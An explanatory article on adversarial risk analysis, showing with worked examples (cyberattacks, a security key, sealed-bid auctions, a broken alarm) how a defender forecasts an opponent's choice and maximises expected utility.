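# Adversarial risk analysis: how to choose against an opponent by forecasting his choice and maximising expected utility

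## The problem of choosing against someone who is also choosing

Adversarial risk analysis (ARA) is a method for advising one party in a conflict. The analyst estimates the probability of each action the opponent might take, then recommends the action that gives the client the best result on average. Statisticians and decision theorists have developed it since 2009, mostly for security, counterterrorism and auctions, where each side has reason to hide what it wants and what it knows.

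Rios Insua, Couce-Vieira and colleagues (2019), in *An Adversarial Risk Analysis Framework for Cybersecurity*, work through a typical case. A company in Spain with 60 people and 90 computers manages documents for its customers online, and must decide which security controls and what insurance to buy for the coming year. A competitor can find out which controls the company has installed. He then decides whether to launch a denial-of-service attack, in which many infected computers flood a site with traffic until nobody can reach it, and how many times to try. If the attack works, the company pays contractual penalties and loses customers, some of them to him. If someone traces the attack to him, he loses his reputation and may face prosecution.

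Writers on the subject call the party they advise the defender ("she") and her opponent the attacker ("he"). Outside security, they usually call them the decision-maker and the rival.

### Utility, probability and trees

ARA extends decision analysis, which grew out of work by Frank Ramsey, John von Neumann, Oskar Morgenstern and Leonard Savage between the 1930s and the 1950s. Decision analysts break a hard choice into smaller judgements and recombine them by arithmetic. *Forecasting Adversarial Actions Using Judgment Decomposition-Recomposition* (Gomez, Rios and colleagues, 2024) points out that comparing whole alternatives in one's head is difficult and invites bias, especially when the results are uncertain and the aims conflict.

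Fire also threatens the Spanish company, and is an easier problem than the competitor. Suppose the building is old and badly wired, and the owner is considering whether to install a fire-protection system. The analyst needs two kinds of numbers from her.

A utility is a number that measures how much she values an outcome. The standard way to find it is to offer her imaginary lotteries. The worst outcome (a fire and no system) has utility 0, and the best (no fire and no money spent) has utility 100. An outcome in between, such as having paid for a system that she never needed, has utility 95 if she would swap it for a lottery with a 95% chance of the best outcome and a 5% chance of the worst, but not for one with a lower chance of the best. Ríos Insua, Banks and colleagues also apply this method to attackers in *Adversarial Risk Analysis as a Decomposition Method for Structured Expert Judgement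 Modelling*.

A subjective probability is a number for how strongly the decision maker believes that something will happen. For example, she might put the chance of a fire this year at 10%. Someone with different information may hold a different number without either of them having made a mistake.

The expected utility of an action is the average of the utilities of its possible outcomes, each weighted by its probability: ψ(d) = Σ p(s|d) × u(d,s), where d is the action and the sum runs over the outcomes s. With made-up utilities for the owner's four outcomes, the sums come out like this:

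| Her choice | Fire (10%) | No fire (90%) | Expected utility |
|---|---|---|---|
| Install the system | 60 | 95 | 91.5 |
| Do without | 0 | 100 | 90 |

A decision tree shows the same problem in order of time. It starts at the left with a decision node, which has one branch for each of the owner's options. Each branch leads to a chance node, which splits into fire and no fire, and the utilities are at the tips. The analyst solves the tree from the tips backwards, a method called backward induction. At each chance node he averages the utilities, weighted by probability (0.1 × 60 + 0.9 × 95 = 91.5 on the upper branch, 0.1 × 0 + 0.9 × 100 = 90 on the lower), and at the decision node he keeps the branch with the higher average. Installing the system is therefore slightly better, but if the owner thought a fire less likely than about 7.7%, she should not install it. Longer trees only need more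 rounds of averaging and choosing.

A tree needs a new branch for every combination of choices and events, so analysts often draw larger problems as influence diagrams, with one node for each decision, uncertainty or utility. *Adversarial Risk Analysis (Overview)* (Banks, Gallego and colleagues, 2020) uses squares for decisions, circles for uncertainties and hexagons for utilities. An arrow into a circle or hexagon means that the node at the arrow's tail influences that uncertainty or utility. An arrow into a square means that the person making that decision already knows the choice or outcome at the arrow's tail.

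When there are two parties, the diagram has squares for both parties' decisions. In the Spanish case, an arrow runs from the company's controls to the competitor's attack because the competitor sees the controls before deciding. Rios and Rios Insua, in *Adversarial Risk Analysis for Counterterrorism Modeling*, give a case with no such arrow, in which the US aviation authority decides whether to put undercover marshals on a plane and the hijackers have to decide without knowing its choice.

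### When a person settles the uncertain branch

Now the threat is a competitor instead of a fire. The four utilities stay the same, so being attacked scores 0 without protection and 60 with it. If records show that attackers hit 5% of firms like hers each year, and the owner uses that rate whether or not she has protection, going without has the higher expected utility, 95 against 93.25.

But most of the firms in those records had protection, and attackers could see it. Suppose this competitor would attack a protected firm with probability 5% and an unprotected one with probability 40%. Then going without protection is worth only 60, while having it is still worth 93.25. The owner calculated correctly, but she applied the odds for protected firms to a firm that had dropped its protection. Dropping it changed what the competitor stood to gain from an attack.

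She could safely use a single probability for fire because, as Rios Insua and colleagues remark, a fire detector makes a fire less harmful but no less likely. They also treat computer viruses as accidents, even though people make them, because most viruses spread everywhere and turn up at random from the company's point of view. An opponent like the competitor, who watches her in particular and responds, needs different treatment.

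### Two older answers

Conventional risk analysts assign fixed odds to an opponent's actions, as a forecaster does to a storm. In the introductory talk *Adversarial Risk Analysis*, Banks accepts fixed odds for accident and life insurance, where hazards arise at random, but rejects them for hazards that come from an intelligent adversary. As the owner has just found, the odds of an opponent's action depend on what he wants and on what he sees her do.

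Game theorists give the opponent aims of his own and solve for both sides at once. Their central idea is the Nash equilibrium, a set of choices, one for each player, in which no player can gain by changing only his own choice. To find one, the analyst needs the utilities and probabilities of both players. The classical theory therefore assumes that these are common knowledge, meaning that everyone knows them, knows that everyone knows them, and so on. If the attacker sees the defence before he moves, he does not need to know the defender's aims, but she must still know his.

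Ekin, Naveiro and colleagues (2019) solve a small cybersecurity case in *Augmented Probability Simulation Methods for Non-cooperative Games*. An organisation with a business worth €7 million chooses among ten levels of protection, numbered 0 to 9, and pays €50,000 more for each step up. A hacker expects €2 million from a successful attack. An attempt costs him €30,000, and a failed one costs a further €500,000. He succeeds half the time against no protection, 10% of the time against level 7 and 5% of the time against level 8. Ekin and colleagues also assume that he will accept a somewhat unfavourable bet for the sake of a large prize. If the defender knows all this, she can work out that he will attack at every level up to 7 but not at levels 8 and 9, so she buys level 8.

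Her best choice depends heavily on his taste for gambling, which she cannot observe. If he cared only about his average gain in money, then with the same figures an attack would no longer be worthwhile for him at level 5, where it has a 20% chance of success, and she could save €150,000 by stopping there. But if she stops there and he does like gambles, he attacks, and she has a 20% chance of losing the whole €7 million.

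Game theorists typically loosen the assumption by using John Harsanyi's games of incomplete information, from 1967, which allow each player some private knowledge and have a Bayes-Nash equilibrium as their solution. The players' beliefs about one another's private knowledge still come from a common prior, a single probability distribution that they all share and all know they share. Rios and Rios Insua find this hardly more realistic for counterterrorism, because enemies would in effect have to disclose their beliefs about each other before anyone could compute the equilibrium.

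Banks and colleagues add that experiments in behavioural economics have repeatedly found that people do not play as game theory prescribes. They also point out that a game may have several equilibria, so the two sides may play their parts in different ones. Finally, they argue that game theory assumes the most damaging opponent possible and so recommends expensive defences. This last complaint applies to contests in which one side's loss is the other's gain, but not to the hacker above, who attacks only when he expects to gain by it. Banks and colleagues concede that none of these complaints is decisive and that game theorists have worked hard to meet them.

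### How the method came about

A further complaint is that an equilibrium does not advise any one party in particular. In workshop slides titled *Adversarial Risk Analysis for Counterterrorism Modeling*, Rios, Rios Insua and Banks (2009) contrast it with an approach they credit to Howard Raiffa, the decision theorist who wrote an early textbook of decision analysis (1968) and *The Art and Science of Negotiation* (1982). Raiffa's approach is asymmetric in that it advises one party on what she ought to do, given probabilities for what the others will do, without assuming that the others follow the same advice.

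In *Subjective Probability and the Theory of Games*, Kadane and Larkey (1982) asked what happens to game theory if a player simply holds subjective probabilities about the others' moves. They argued that many of its classifications lose their importance, including the distinctions between two-player games and games with more players, and between games of pure conflict and other games, while the difference between playing once and playing repeatedly matters more. This makes sense, because a player who meets the same opponent again has evidence about him.

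Neither Raiffa nor Kadane and Larkey explained how to find the probabilities of the opponent's choices. Rios and Rios Insua, citing Harsanyi, call the difficulty of assessing them the key objection to this approach. In 2002 Elisabeth Paté-Cornell and Seth Guikema modelled the attacker's problem from the defender's side, using single best guesses for his utilities and probabilities, and made the probability of each attack proportional to its expected utility for him. Rios and Rios Insua object that an attacker who maximised expected utility would always take his best option.

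The question became a public one in the United States soon afterwards. In 2006 the Department of Homeland Security produced a risk assessment of bioterrorism, and that August the National Research Council, which ran expert studies for the US National Academies, convened a committee to review it. The department's analysts had used an event tree, a tree made up entirely of chance nodes. As the National Academies described it, the tree started with how often anyone would begin an attack, then covered the choice of target and biological agent, followed by production, release and consequences.

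The National Research Council's *Department of Homeland Security Bioterrorism Risk Assessment* (2008) criticises the department for modelling some defensive choices and terrorists' deliberate decisions, such as which target and germ to pick, as random events. It also objects that the department's probabilities for the terrorists' decisions took no account of how much harm an attack could do. Its other criticisms include mathematical and statistical mistakes that had corrupted the results, and models far more detailed than the data could support.

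The department received a draft in January 2008 and disputed it in a technical review of its own, Department of Homeland Security (2008). One attachment to the review contains a letter of 21 May 2008 to the president of the National Academy of Sciences. The letter discusses a recommendation on which the committee had partly based its view that the government should discard the 2006 assessment. The attachment also contains a poll of risk and decision analysts and a survey of earlier work that applied such methods to intelligent adversaries.

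Outside experts also disagreed, and some continued to defend event trees. They were right that an analyst can write a different attack probability on the tree for each possible defence, but the tree does not help her find those probabilities. Raiffa, Kadane and Larkey had left the same problem unsolved.

*Adversarial Risk Analysis* (Rios Insua, Rios and Banks, 2009), published in the *Journal of the American Statistical Association*, presents a method for advising one side. It gets the probabilities of the opponent's choices by analysing his decision, allowing for the analyst's uncertainty about his aims and beliefs. The main application was to auctions, and papers on counterterrorism followed. The book *Adversarial risk analysis* (Banks, Rios and Insua, 2015) gathers this work, also covers opponents who reason only a few steps ahead (level-k reasoning), and ends its examples with a long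 case study in railway security. It won the International Society for Bayesian Analysis's De Groot Prize in 2017.

The decision-maker lists her possible actions. For each combination of her action and her rival's, she states how likely she thinks each outcome is and how much she values it. She then models the rival's decision as she believes he sees it, assigning probabilities to the possible aims and beliefs he might have where she is unsure of them. She repeatedly draws from these possibilities and solves his problem for each draw. The share of draws in which an action is best for him is her probability that he will take it. Finally, she averages the utility of each of her own actions over his possible actions and over chance, and chooses the action with the highest average.

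## The calculation, from the last outcome back to the first choice

In the fire problem, the owner averaged once, over fire and no fire, and then compared her two options. With a rival, she doesn't know what he will do or how each of his possible choices will turn out, so she averages twice before comparing her options.

### His decision in her tree

The decision-maker cannot solve a diagram with a decision square for each party as it stands, because she chooses at only one of the squares. *Computational adversarial risk analysis for general security games* (2025) draws a simple security game once for both sides and once for the defender alone. In the defender's version, the attacker's decision is one of her uncertainties. Rios and Rios Insua make the same change in a decision tree by replacing the attacker's square with a circle. The circle has the same branches, one for each action he could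 take, but when she works back through it, she averages over them instead of picking one.

Instead of averaging at that point, she could keep the branch that is best for him, as a game theorist would, or the branch that is worst for her, as a very cautious planner would. To average, she needs a probability for each branch. The circle means that she does not know his choice, not that he acts at random. He may have decided weeks ago.

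### The formulas

The calculation has three inputs:

- u_D(d,a,s), how much she values outcome s if she has done d and he has done a;
- p_D(s|d,a), her probability of outcome s given those two actions (the bar means "given");
- p_D(a|d), her probability that he does a after she has done d, which is the rival forecast.

She starts at the tips of the tree and averages over outcomes:

ψ_D(d,a) = ∫ u_D(d,a,s) p_D(s|d,a) ds

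An integral is a sum for quantities that vary continuously, such as the fraction of her assets that she loses. It becomes an ordinary sum when there are finitely many possibilities (Ejaz, Joshi and Joe, 2020, *Adversarial Risk Analysis for First-Price Sealed-Bid Auctions*). She uses her utilities and outcome probabilities to calculate a table of expected utilities, with a row for each of her actions and a column for each of his. She has not yet judged how likely he is to choose each action.

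Then she averages each row over his actions:

ψ_D(d) = ∫ ψ_D(d,a) p_D(a|d) da

The table and the forecast go in. One number for each of her own actions comes out.

Finally she chooses:

d* = arg max ψ_D(d)

Here "arg max" means the action d that makes ψ_D(d) largest. Joshi, Rios and Rios (2019), in *Insider threat modeling*, describe the whole procedure as integrating out uncertainty at the random nodes and maximising at the decision nodes.

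As with the fire, she works backwards through the order of events, here because the probability of each outcome depends on what he has done. Banks and colleagues write both averages as a single double integral, which gives the same answer. Keeping the averages separate is useful because the forecast, usually the disputed input, enters only at the second one. If new intelligence about the rival arrives, the analyst can keep the table and redo only the last two lines.

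Banks and colleagues call the forecast the hardest input to get. Risk analysts have established ways to find the outcome probabilities, and decision analysts have ways to find the utilities. A later section explains how analysts obtain the forecast.

### Whether he sees her move first

The Spanish company's competitor sees its security controls before he acts, so the company needs a separate forecast of his action for each set of controls it is considering. The forecast is written p_D(a|d), where d is the set of controls, and the influence diagram shows this dependence as an arrow from the company's square to the competitor's.

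If he has to choose without seeing her move, there is no such arrow and the forecast is p_D(a), a single set of probabilities that she uses in every row of the table. He can still guess at her move, and his guess will affect what he does, but it will be the same guess whichever action she has taken. (Forecasting that guess is a further difficulty of simultaneous moves.) If he can see part of her move, say that she has hired guards but not how many, the forecast should vary only with the part he sees.

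In a sealed-bid auction, each bidder's move is hidden from the others because all bids are submitted at the same time. The highest bidder wins and pays the amount bid. In an example from Ejaz and colleagues, Brenda bids against Charles for an item worth $150 to her. Her forecast of his bid has a nearly even probability density from zero to about $150, which then falls to zero at $200. The probability that he bids less than b is F(b) = 9b/1600 − b⁹/(8 × 200⁹).

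If she bids b and Charles bids less, she gains 150 − b, and otherwise she gains nothing. Her average gain is therefore (150 − b) × F(b), where F(b) is the forecast probability that Charles bids less than b. If she cares only about her average gain in dollars, her best bid is almost exactly $75, which is worth $31.60 on average. Bids of $50 and $100 win about 28% and 56% of the time, and each is worth $28.10. Raising her bid changes her chance of winning but not the forecast F, because Charles seals his envelope without knowing her bid.

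The number of forecasts grows with the number of rivals, but more slowly than in game theory. In a simple simultaneous game with n players, Joshi and colleagues count n − 1 probability distributions for one party, who has to forecast each of the others once. A Bayesian game theorist needs n × (n − 1), because every player must have beliefs about every other.

### Two routes and a security key

Ríos Insua and colleagues work through a complete case in which the rival does see the defender's move. The defender is a user who has to connect to a site. She can take a safe route for €150,000, where nobody can attack her, or use a dangerous protocol that costs nothing in itself but exposes her to a cybercriminal. If she chooses the protocol, she can use it as it is or buy a security key for €50,000 that limits the damage.

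If the criminal attacks, she loses some fraction of her assets, and losing all of them would cost her €200,000. She expects to lose 60% without the key and 30% with it. She is quite unsure of both figures and describes her uncertainty with beta distributions, a standard family for quantities between 0 and 1.

Her utility for a total cost of x euros is 1 − e^(0.00003x). It is zero if she pays nothing, and it falls increasingly fast as the cost rises. Her utility is −3.48 at a cost of €50,000, −89.02 at €150,000, and about −402 at €200,000, so she is strongly averse to large losses. The next section examines how much of the result depends on this aversion.

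Averaging over outcomes gives the two middle columns of this table. The attack probabilities and the second average are on the right.

| Her choice | He does not attack | He attacks | Her probability of an attack | Expected utility |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Safe route | −89.02 | not possible | 0 | −89.02 |
| Dangerous protocol, no key | 0 | −162.32 | 0.66 | −107.13 |
| Dangerous protocol with key | −3.48 | −111.50 | 0.23 | −28.32 |

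The figure of −162.32 is the average of 1 − e^(6θ) over the possible fractions θ, where the 6 is 0.00003 × 200,000. The average loss in an attack without the key is €120,000, and a certain loss of that size would score −35.60. The attack's score is much lower because her distribution for θ is very spread out. It implies a nearly 40% chance that she loses more than nine tenths of her assets, and each of those cases scores between −220 and −402. With the key, that chance is about 2%. An attack then still scores −111.50, partly because she has already spent €50,000 on the key and each further euro lost lowers her utility by more.

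Ríos Insua and colleagues get the attack probabilities by simulating the criminal's decision a million times. Without the key, her expected utility is 0.34 × 0 + 0.66 × (−162.32) = −107.13. With the key, it is 0.77 × (−3.48) + 0.23 × (−111.50) = −28.32. The safe route has no chance of an attack, so its value does not change. The largest of the three values is −28.32, so she should use the dangerous protocol with the key.

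Utilities on this scale are hard to interpret, but she can convert each one into money by finding the certain cost she would dislike as much. The safe route already has a certain cost of €150,000. Going without the key is as bad for her as a certain cost of about €156,000, slightly worse than the safe route. Buying the key is as bad as a certain cost of about €113,000, made up of its €50,000 price and about €63,000 for the remaining risk of an attack.

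When an analyst cannot calculate these averages exactly, Joshi and colleagues estimate them by Monte Carlo simulation. For each of her actions, a computer draws an action for him from the forecast, draws an outcome given both actions, and records her utility. It repeats this many times and averages the utilities. For the key, a single draw can give a utility from −3.48, when he does not attack, to about −1,807, when he attacks and she loses everything. An average of 100 draws would typically be off by about 12. With 10,000 draws the typical error is a little over 1, which is small compared with the gap of 60 between the key and the next best option.

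### What the key does to the forecast

The key both limits the damage from an attack and makes an attack less likely. If the criminal could not tell whether she had a key, the attack probability would be 0.66 in both rows, and the key would only limit the damage. Her expected utility would then be −74.77 with the key, compared with −107.13 without it. Because he can see the key, she can use 0.23 for that row, which raises the value to −28.32. So more than half of the key's benefit, in utility terms, comes from deterring him.

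If the key were invisible, her choice would depend on a single probability, q. Below about 6%, the key would not be worth its price, and she should use the dangerous protocol without it. Between 6% and 79% she should buy the key, and above 79% she should take the safe route. These thresholds follow from the table and require no further information about him.

The hidden and visible cases also differ in which actions she can rule out in advance. One action dominates another if it gives her more utility whatever the rival does. Banks and colleagues state that when the two sides move simultaneously, and she gives every action of his some probability, the method never recommends a dominated action. The probabilities she gives his actions are the same whichever action she chooses, so a dominated action has lower expected utility than the one that dominates it.

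When he can see her move, the weights differ from row to row and the argument fails. Suppose she can buy a fake key for €10,000 that looks real and protects nothing. Whether or not he attacks, she ends up €10,000 worse off than with no key. But if seeing it lowered his probability of attacking from 66% to below about 49%, buying it would still be better than having no key. Shopkeepers who put up dummy cameras rely on the same effect.

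### Assuming that he will attack

A cautious planner might refuse to put a probability on the criminal's behaviour and prepare for the worst he could do. She gives each of her actions the lowest value in its row and picks the action whose lowest value is highest. The safe route gets −89.02, and the dangerous protocol gets −162.32 without the key and −111.50 with it. So she takes the safe route and pays €150,000, three times the price of the key.

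By the defender's forecast, this is overspending, because the safe route is €37,000 worse than the key, counting the risk. Banks and colleagues complain about this kind of expensive protection, which comes from ignoring what the attack would be worth to the criminal. In the example, the defender thinks an attack costs him about €15,000 to mount and that seizing everything would bring him about €30,000. If he expects to take 60% of it, he gains €3,000 on average. If the key cuts that to 30%, he loses €6,000 on average. She still gives him a 23% chance of trying, because he likes gambles and she is unsure of all these figures, whereas the cautious planner in effect assumes that he will certainly try.

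She would be right to choose the safe route if an attack were likely enough. With the key, the expected utility is −3.48 if he never attacks, and it falls by 108.02 as the probability goes from 0 to 1. Writing q for the probability of an attack on a user with a key, the key and the safe route are equally good when

−3.48 − 108.02q = −89.02,

so q = 85.54/108.02, or about 0.79. Below that she should buy the key, and above it she should take the safe route.

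This break-even figure is often more useful than the forecast itself. Two advisers who put the probability of an attack at 10% and 60% should both recommend the key, and only someone who can argue for a figure above 79% has a reason to object to it. A user who has no idea what the criminal will do can still ask herself whether she thinks an attack is more than 79% likely, which is much easier than estimating the exact probability.

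The cautious rule has the advantage of using only her own utilities and her own estimates of damage, so she cannot go wrong by misjudging him. If she has the key and is mistaken about his motives, she faces −111.50, which could not happen on the safe route. How much this matters depends on how far she trusts her picture of him. With the averaging method, she can express distrust by raising the attack probability, and the break-even figure shows how far she would have to raise it to change her choice.

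### Assuming that she knows his reply

Ekin and colleagues begin with a defender who knows the attacker's utilities and probabilities. For each of her actions d, she works out his one best reply, a*(d), and gives d the value ψ_D(d,a*(d)). Game theorists use this rule for a rival who moves second. The averaging formula reduces to this rule if the forecast puts probability 1 on a*(d).

In the route example, if the criminal's costs, gains, beliefs and taste for risk are each set to the middle of the range that Ríos Insua and colleagues give, he attacks a user without a key and leaves a user with one alone. A defender who treats these values as known therefore gives the key −3.48, the value of certainly not being attacked, and buys it. The defender with the forecast also buys it, but she puts her total cost at the equivalent of €113,000, while the first defender believes hers will be €50,000.

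The difference would matter if the price of the safe route fell to €100,000, where the route would score −19.09. A defender certain of the opponent's reply would still buy the key, but a defender using the forecast would switch to the safe route.

Ekin and colleagues' own case, with ten levels of protection, is a clearer example of how certain a defender must be about the hacker's choice. The defender who knew how he would choose bought level 8. Her utility for a cost of x million euros is −e^(0.4x). At level 8, her expected utility is −1.197 if he stays away and −2.122 if he attacks. Level 9 costs €50,000 more, which lowers her expected utility only slightly if he stays away, to −1.221. But it is much harder to break into, so her expected utility if he attacks is much higher, at −1.410. Even if she thinks he is just as likely to attack level 9 as level 8, level 8 is the better choice only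 if she is at least about 97% sure that he won't attack.

### Slips in the published example

In the route example, Ríos Insua and colleagues give the defender's uncertainty about the fraction lost as a standard deviation of 0.15 without the key and 0.07 with it. These numbers are the variances of the beta distributions they use, which have parameters 0.36 and 0.24 without the key and 0.6 and 1.4 with it. The standard deviations are about 0.39 and 0.26, so the distributions are much wider than the text suggests.

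The published utilities come from the wide distributions, so the example is consistent once the label is changed. But the label affects the comparison with the cautious planner. If the standard deviations were 0.15 and 0.07, an attack would score about −52 without the key and −29 with it. Both are better than the safe route's −89, so even a planner who was certain of an attack would buy the key. The safe route is attractive to her in the published version only because the wide distributions give a substantial chance of near-total loss.

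The other discrepancy is that the text and the simulation algorithm give different ranges for the parameters of the criminal's beliefs about how much he would take. For a user with a key, for instance, the text has one parameter between 2 and 4 and the other between 6 and 8, while the algorithm has them between 0 and 3 and between 1 and 6. In the table, these ranges affect only the attack probabilities of 0.66 and 0.23, so a reader who reruns the simulation with the set not used for the table may get somewhat different probabilities.

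The recommendation to use the key would not change even if the forecast attack probabilities were quite wrong. With the defender's utilities as published, the key has a higher expected utility than the safe route unless the probability of an attack with the key rises from 0.23 to above 0.79. It also has a higher expected utility than the dangerous protocol without a key unless the attack probability for that option falls from 0.66 to below about 0.17.

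## What the decision-maker's own utility and probabilities contribute

The criminal in the route example sees the user's defence before he moves, so the forecast of 0.66 without the key and 0.23 with it applies to any user he treats as the same kind of target. Two users who agree on that forecast can still reasonably choose differently.

A risk-neutral user cares only about her average cost in euros. The safe route costs her €150,000. The dangerous protocol costs 0.66 × 120,000 = €79,200 on average without a key, and 50,000 + 0.23 × 60,000 = €63,800 with one. She buys the key, as the published user does, but ranks the other two options in the opposite order. She would never take the safe route, because even if an attack were certain, her average cost with the key would be only €110,000. But her choice between the key and no key depends more on the forecast. She should go without the key if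 the probability of an attack on an unprotected user is below 0.53, compared with 0.17 for the published user.

A second risk-neutral user has only €100,000 to lose, though the criminal cannot tell. Her average cost is €39,600 without the key and €56,900 with it, so she should go without. A third user, with the full €200,000 at stake and a stronger dislike of large losses than the published one, should take the safe route. All three can use the same forecast without any of them making a mistake.

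### Measuring her attitude to risk

The owner of the badly wired building found her utilities by the probability-equivalence method, adjusting a lottery's odds. With the certainty-equivalence method, she would have fixed the lottery and adjusted the sure amount she compared with it. *Probability Versus Certainty Equivalence Methods in Utility Measurement* describes these as the two most frequently used procedures.

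The analysts for the Spanish document company assigned a utility of 1 to a cost of zero and a utility of 0 to a cost of €7 million, a little above the worst loss they thought reasonable. Using information from the company, they put the utility of losing €2.66 million at about 0.5. This means the company would be about equally content to lose €2.66 million for certain or to toss a coin between losing nothing and losing €7 million.

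The coin toss costs €3.5 million on average, and a risk-averse company would pay more than that to avoid it. The company's analysts describe it as risk-averse, but they recorded that it would pay only €2.66 million, which is a risk-seeking answer.

The way the analyst asks about utilities can distort the answers. According to *Lottery Equivalents*, the standard methods give utilities that change with the probabilities in the questions, and they carry any bias in one answer into the next question. The paper links the first fault to the certainty effect, people's tendency to give extra weight to a sure result, and proposes comparing two lotteries so that neither option is certain. The certainty effect may have influenced the Spanish company's answer, since a sure loss can look worse than it should beside a loss that might not happen.

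Wakker and Deneffe (1996) propose a method for measuring the decision-maker's utility that works even when she misjudges the probabilities or does not know them. The analyst first finds the amount x₁ that makes her indifferent between a bet that pays x₁ if it rains and €100 if not, and one that pays €1,000 if it rains and €500 if not. He then finds the amount x₂ that makes her indifferent between a bet that pays x₂ if it rains and €100 if not, and one that pays x₁ if it rains and €500 if not. Each time, the larger prize for rain makes up for the same €400 reduction if it stays dry. The step from €1,000 to x₁ is therefore worth as much to her as the step from x₁ to x₂, whatever she thinks the chance of rain is. The method needs a few more questions and somewhat more complicated bets.

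### The exponential curve

The analyst usually fits a curve through the few points that the answers give. Ríos Insua and colleagues use the utility 1 − e^(λx) for a cost of x euros, where λ, the coefficient of absolute risk aversion, is 0.00003. *Optimally Blending Honeypots into Production Networks* (2024), a study of where to place decoy computers, describes this coefficient as roughly how much average value a person will give up to be certain of what she will get. A positive coefficient means risk aversion, zero means risk neutrality and a negative one means a taste for risk.

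With this curve, an unavoidable extra cost does not change which gambles she will accept, because it multiplies every e^(λx) by the same number. The analyst can therefore find λ by asking one question, which is the largest amount X at which she would still accept an even chance of winning X or losing half of X. The value of λ is then about 0.96/X. For the published user, X is about €32,000, so the largest such gamble she would accept is a coin toss to win €32,000 or lose €16,000.

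That sounds like ordinary caution, but for larger sums the same curve implies that she would pay €50,000 to avoid a 1% chance of losing €200,000, an expected loss of only €2,000. An analyst should ask her about this choice too. If she would not pay, either her coefficient is too high or the exponential curve does not suit her over so wide a range.

The advice is the same for any lower coefficient. The table gives the certain cost that she would dislike as much as each option, using the same forecast and the published damage distributions.

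| Coefficient λ | Protocol with key | Protocol, no key | Safe route |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 (risk-neutral) | €63,800 | €79,200 | €150,000 |
| 1 × 10⁻⁵ | €73,100 | €115,200 | €150,000 |
| 3 × 10⁻⁵ (published) | €112,600 | €156,100 | €150,000 |
| 5 × 10⁻⁵ | €149,600 | €170,800 | €150,000 |
| 6 × 10⁻⁵ | €161,800 | €174,900 | €150,000 |

The safe route becomes better than the unprotected protocol when λ exceeds about 2.5 × 10⁻⁵, and better than the key when λ exceeds about 5.03 × 10⁻⁵. A user should therefore take the safe route if she would refuse a coin toss that would win her €19,100 or lose her half that amount. The key does worse as λ rises because a very risk-averse user gives most of the weight to the small chance of losing everything even with the key.

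Analysts often vary the risk-aversion coefficient to see whether their advice would change, but the test is useful only if the utility function is concave, as risk aversion requires. Rajala (2026), in *Integrating Adversarial Risk Analysis in Cyber Resilience Assessment*, studies a small water utility that faces denial-of-service attacks and has €4,800 to spend. The best plan was comprehensive insurance with no technical protection, and it remained so as Rajala raised the coefficient from 0.1 to 30. He took this as a sign that the advice suits a defender with any degree of risk aversion.

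Rajala adapted his utility curve from the Spanish company's, and it bends the same way. With the coefficient at 1, a certain loss of half the worst possible amount has a utility of 0.38, while a coin toss between no loss and the worst loss has an expected utility of 0.5. At 10, the certain loss falls to 0.007 and the coin toss stays at 0.5. Raising the coefficient makes this defender more willing to gamble, so the runs show that the advice holds for defenders who favour gambling to different degrees. Testing it for risk-averse defenders would require negative coefficients in Rajala's formula.

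### Bidding in a sealed auction

The route example offers only three options, so a change in attitude to risk alters the best choice only when it crosses a threshold. In an auction, any such change moves the best bid a little. Brenda, who valued the item at $150, did best by bidding about $75 when she cared only about her average gain.

Ejaz and colleagues also give her a power utility, so a profit of 150 − b has utility (150 − b)^r. She is risk-neutral at r = 1 and more risk-averse at smaller r. At r = 0.5, for example, she values a coin toss for $100 or nothing at only $25. Her chance of winning is nearly proportional to her bid, so she chooses b to maximise (150 − b)^r × b. At the best bid, one more dollar would raise her chance of winning by a proportion 1/b and lower the utility of her profit by an equal proportion, r/(150 − b), so b = 150/(1 + r).

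With the exact forecast, the best bid is $78.93 at r = 0.9 and $99.88 at r = 0.5, and the formula gives $78.95 and $100. Risk aversion makes her bid more, because a higher bid lowers her chance of ending up with nothing. At r = 0.5 she wins 56% of the time instead of 42%, but her average profit is about $3.50 lower. The published table lists $148.38 for r = 0.05, which must be a mistake, because that is the best bid for r = 0.01. The best bid for r = 0.05 is about $142.40.

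Ejaz and colleagues object that this utility lets her bid more money than she has. The usual way to include her wealth w is to apply the exponent to everything she would own, so that winning is worth (w + 150 − b)^r and losing is worth w^r. A bidder with $50 and r = 0.5 should then bid $82.14, which she could not pay. They also dislike that her bid falls as her wealth rises. With $150 she bids $78.46, although people usually want more of most goods as they grow richer.

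They also argue that w^r implies that her wealth changes when she loses the auction. This is a misreading, because w^r is the utility of her wealth, and she still has w dollars.

Their remedy values winning at w + (150 − b)^a and losing at w, and assumes that the bidder has at least as much money as the item is worth to her. Her wealth w then doesn't affect her choice of b, and her best bid never exceeds her wealth. To make richer bidders bid more, they lower the exponent a as wealth rises. In a version with a reserve price of $30 and a slightly different forecast, a bidder with r = 0.5 raises her bid from $108.43 to $114.34 when her wealth goes from $150 to $200.

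The remedy prevents impossible bids only by excluding anyone who values the item at more than she owns. It would be simpler to keep the usual utility and forbid bids above her wealth w, in which case the bidder with $50 should bid all of it. They also assume the rise in bids with wealth rather than deriving it. If Brenda wants the item more when she is richer, it would be more natural to raise the $150 that the item is worth to her and leave her attitude to risk unchanged.

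### Her probabilities and his

Her outcome probabilities are also her own judgments, and reasonable people can disagree about them. Rajala cites two industry reports for 2025 on denial-of-service attacks, one giving an average strength of 2.69 gigabits per second and the other 23. A defender who believes the first will expect modest protection to stop most attacks, but one who believes the second will not.

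The decision-maker and her rival may disagree about how likely an attack is to succeed, and it is easy to use one probability for both by mistake. His probability affects whether he attacks, so she uses it to forecast his choice, then uses her own to calculate her expected utility if he attacks.

Suppose a risk-neutral shopkeeper has €100,000 of stock and a broken alarm. She knows that a break-in would succeed 80% of the time, but a burglar who sees the alarm box on the wall thinks his chance is 10%. He would gain €20,000 from success and lose €10,000 from failure, so he expects to lose €7,000 by trying. Because she is unsure of his figures, she puts the probability of an attempt at 10% rather than zero. If he knew the true chance of success, he would expect to gain €14,000, and she would put the probability of an attempt at 90%. Repairing the alarm would cut the true chance of success to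 10% without changing anything he can see.

| Probability of success she uses | Average loss, broken alarm | Average loss, repaired alarm | Most she should pay for the repair |
|---|---|---|---|
| Hers for her losses, his for the forecast | €8,000 | €1,000 | €7,000 |
| His for both | €1,000 | €1,000 | nothing |
| Hers for both | €72,000 | €1,000 | €71,000 |

The first row is correct. If she uses his 10% for both, she acts as if his ignorance protected her stock and refuses a repair that costs €5,000. If she uses her 80% for both, she assumes that he knows about the alarm, and she would pay €50,000 for a repair worth €7,000.

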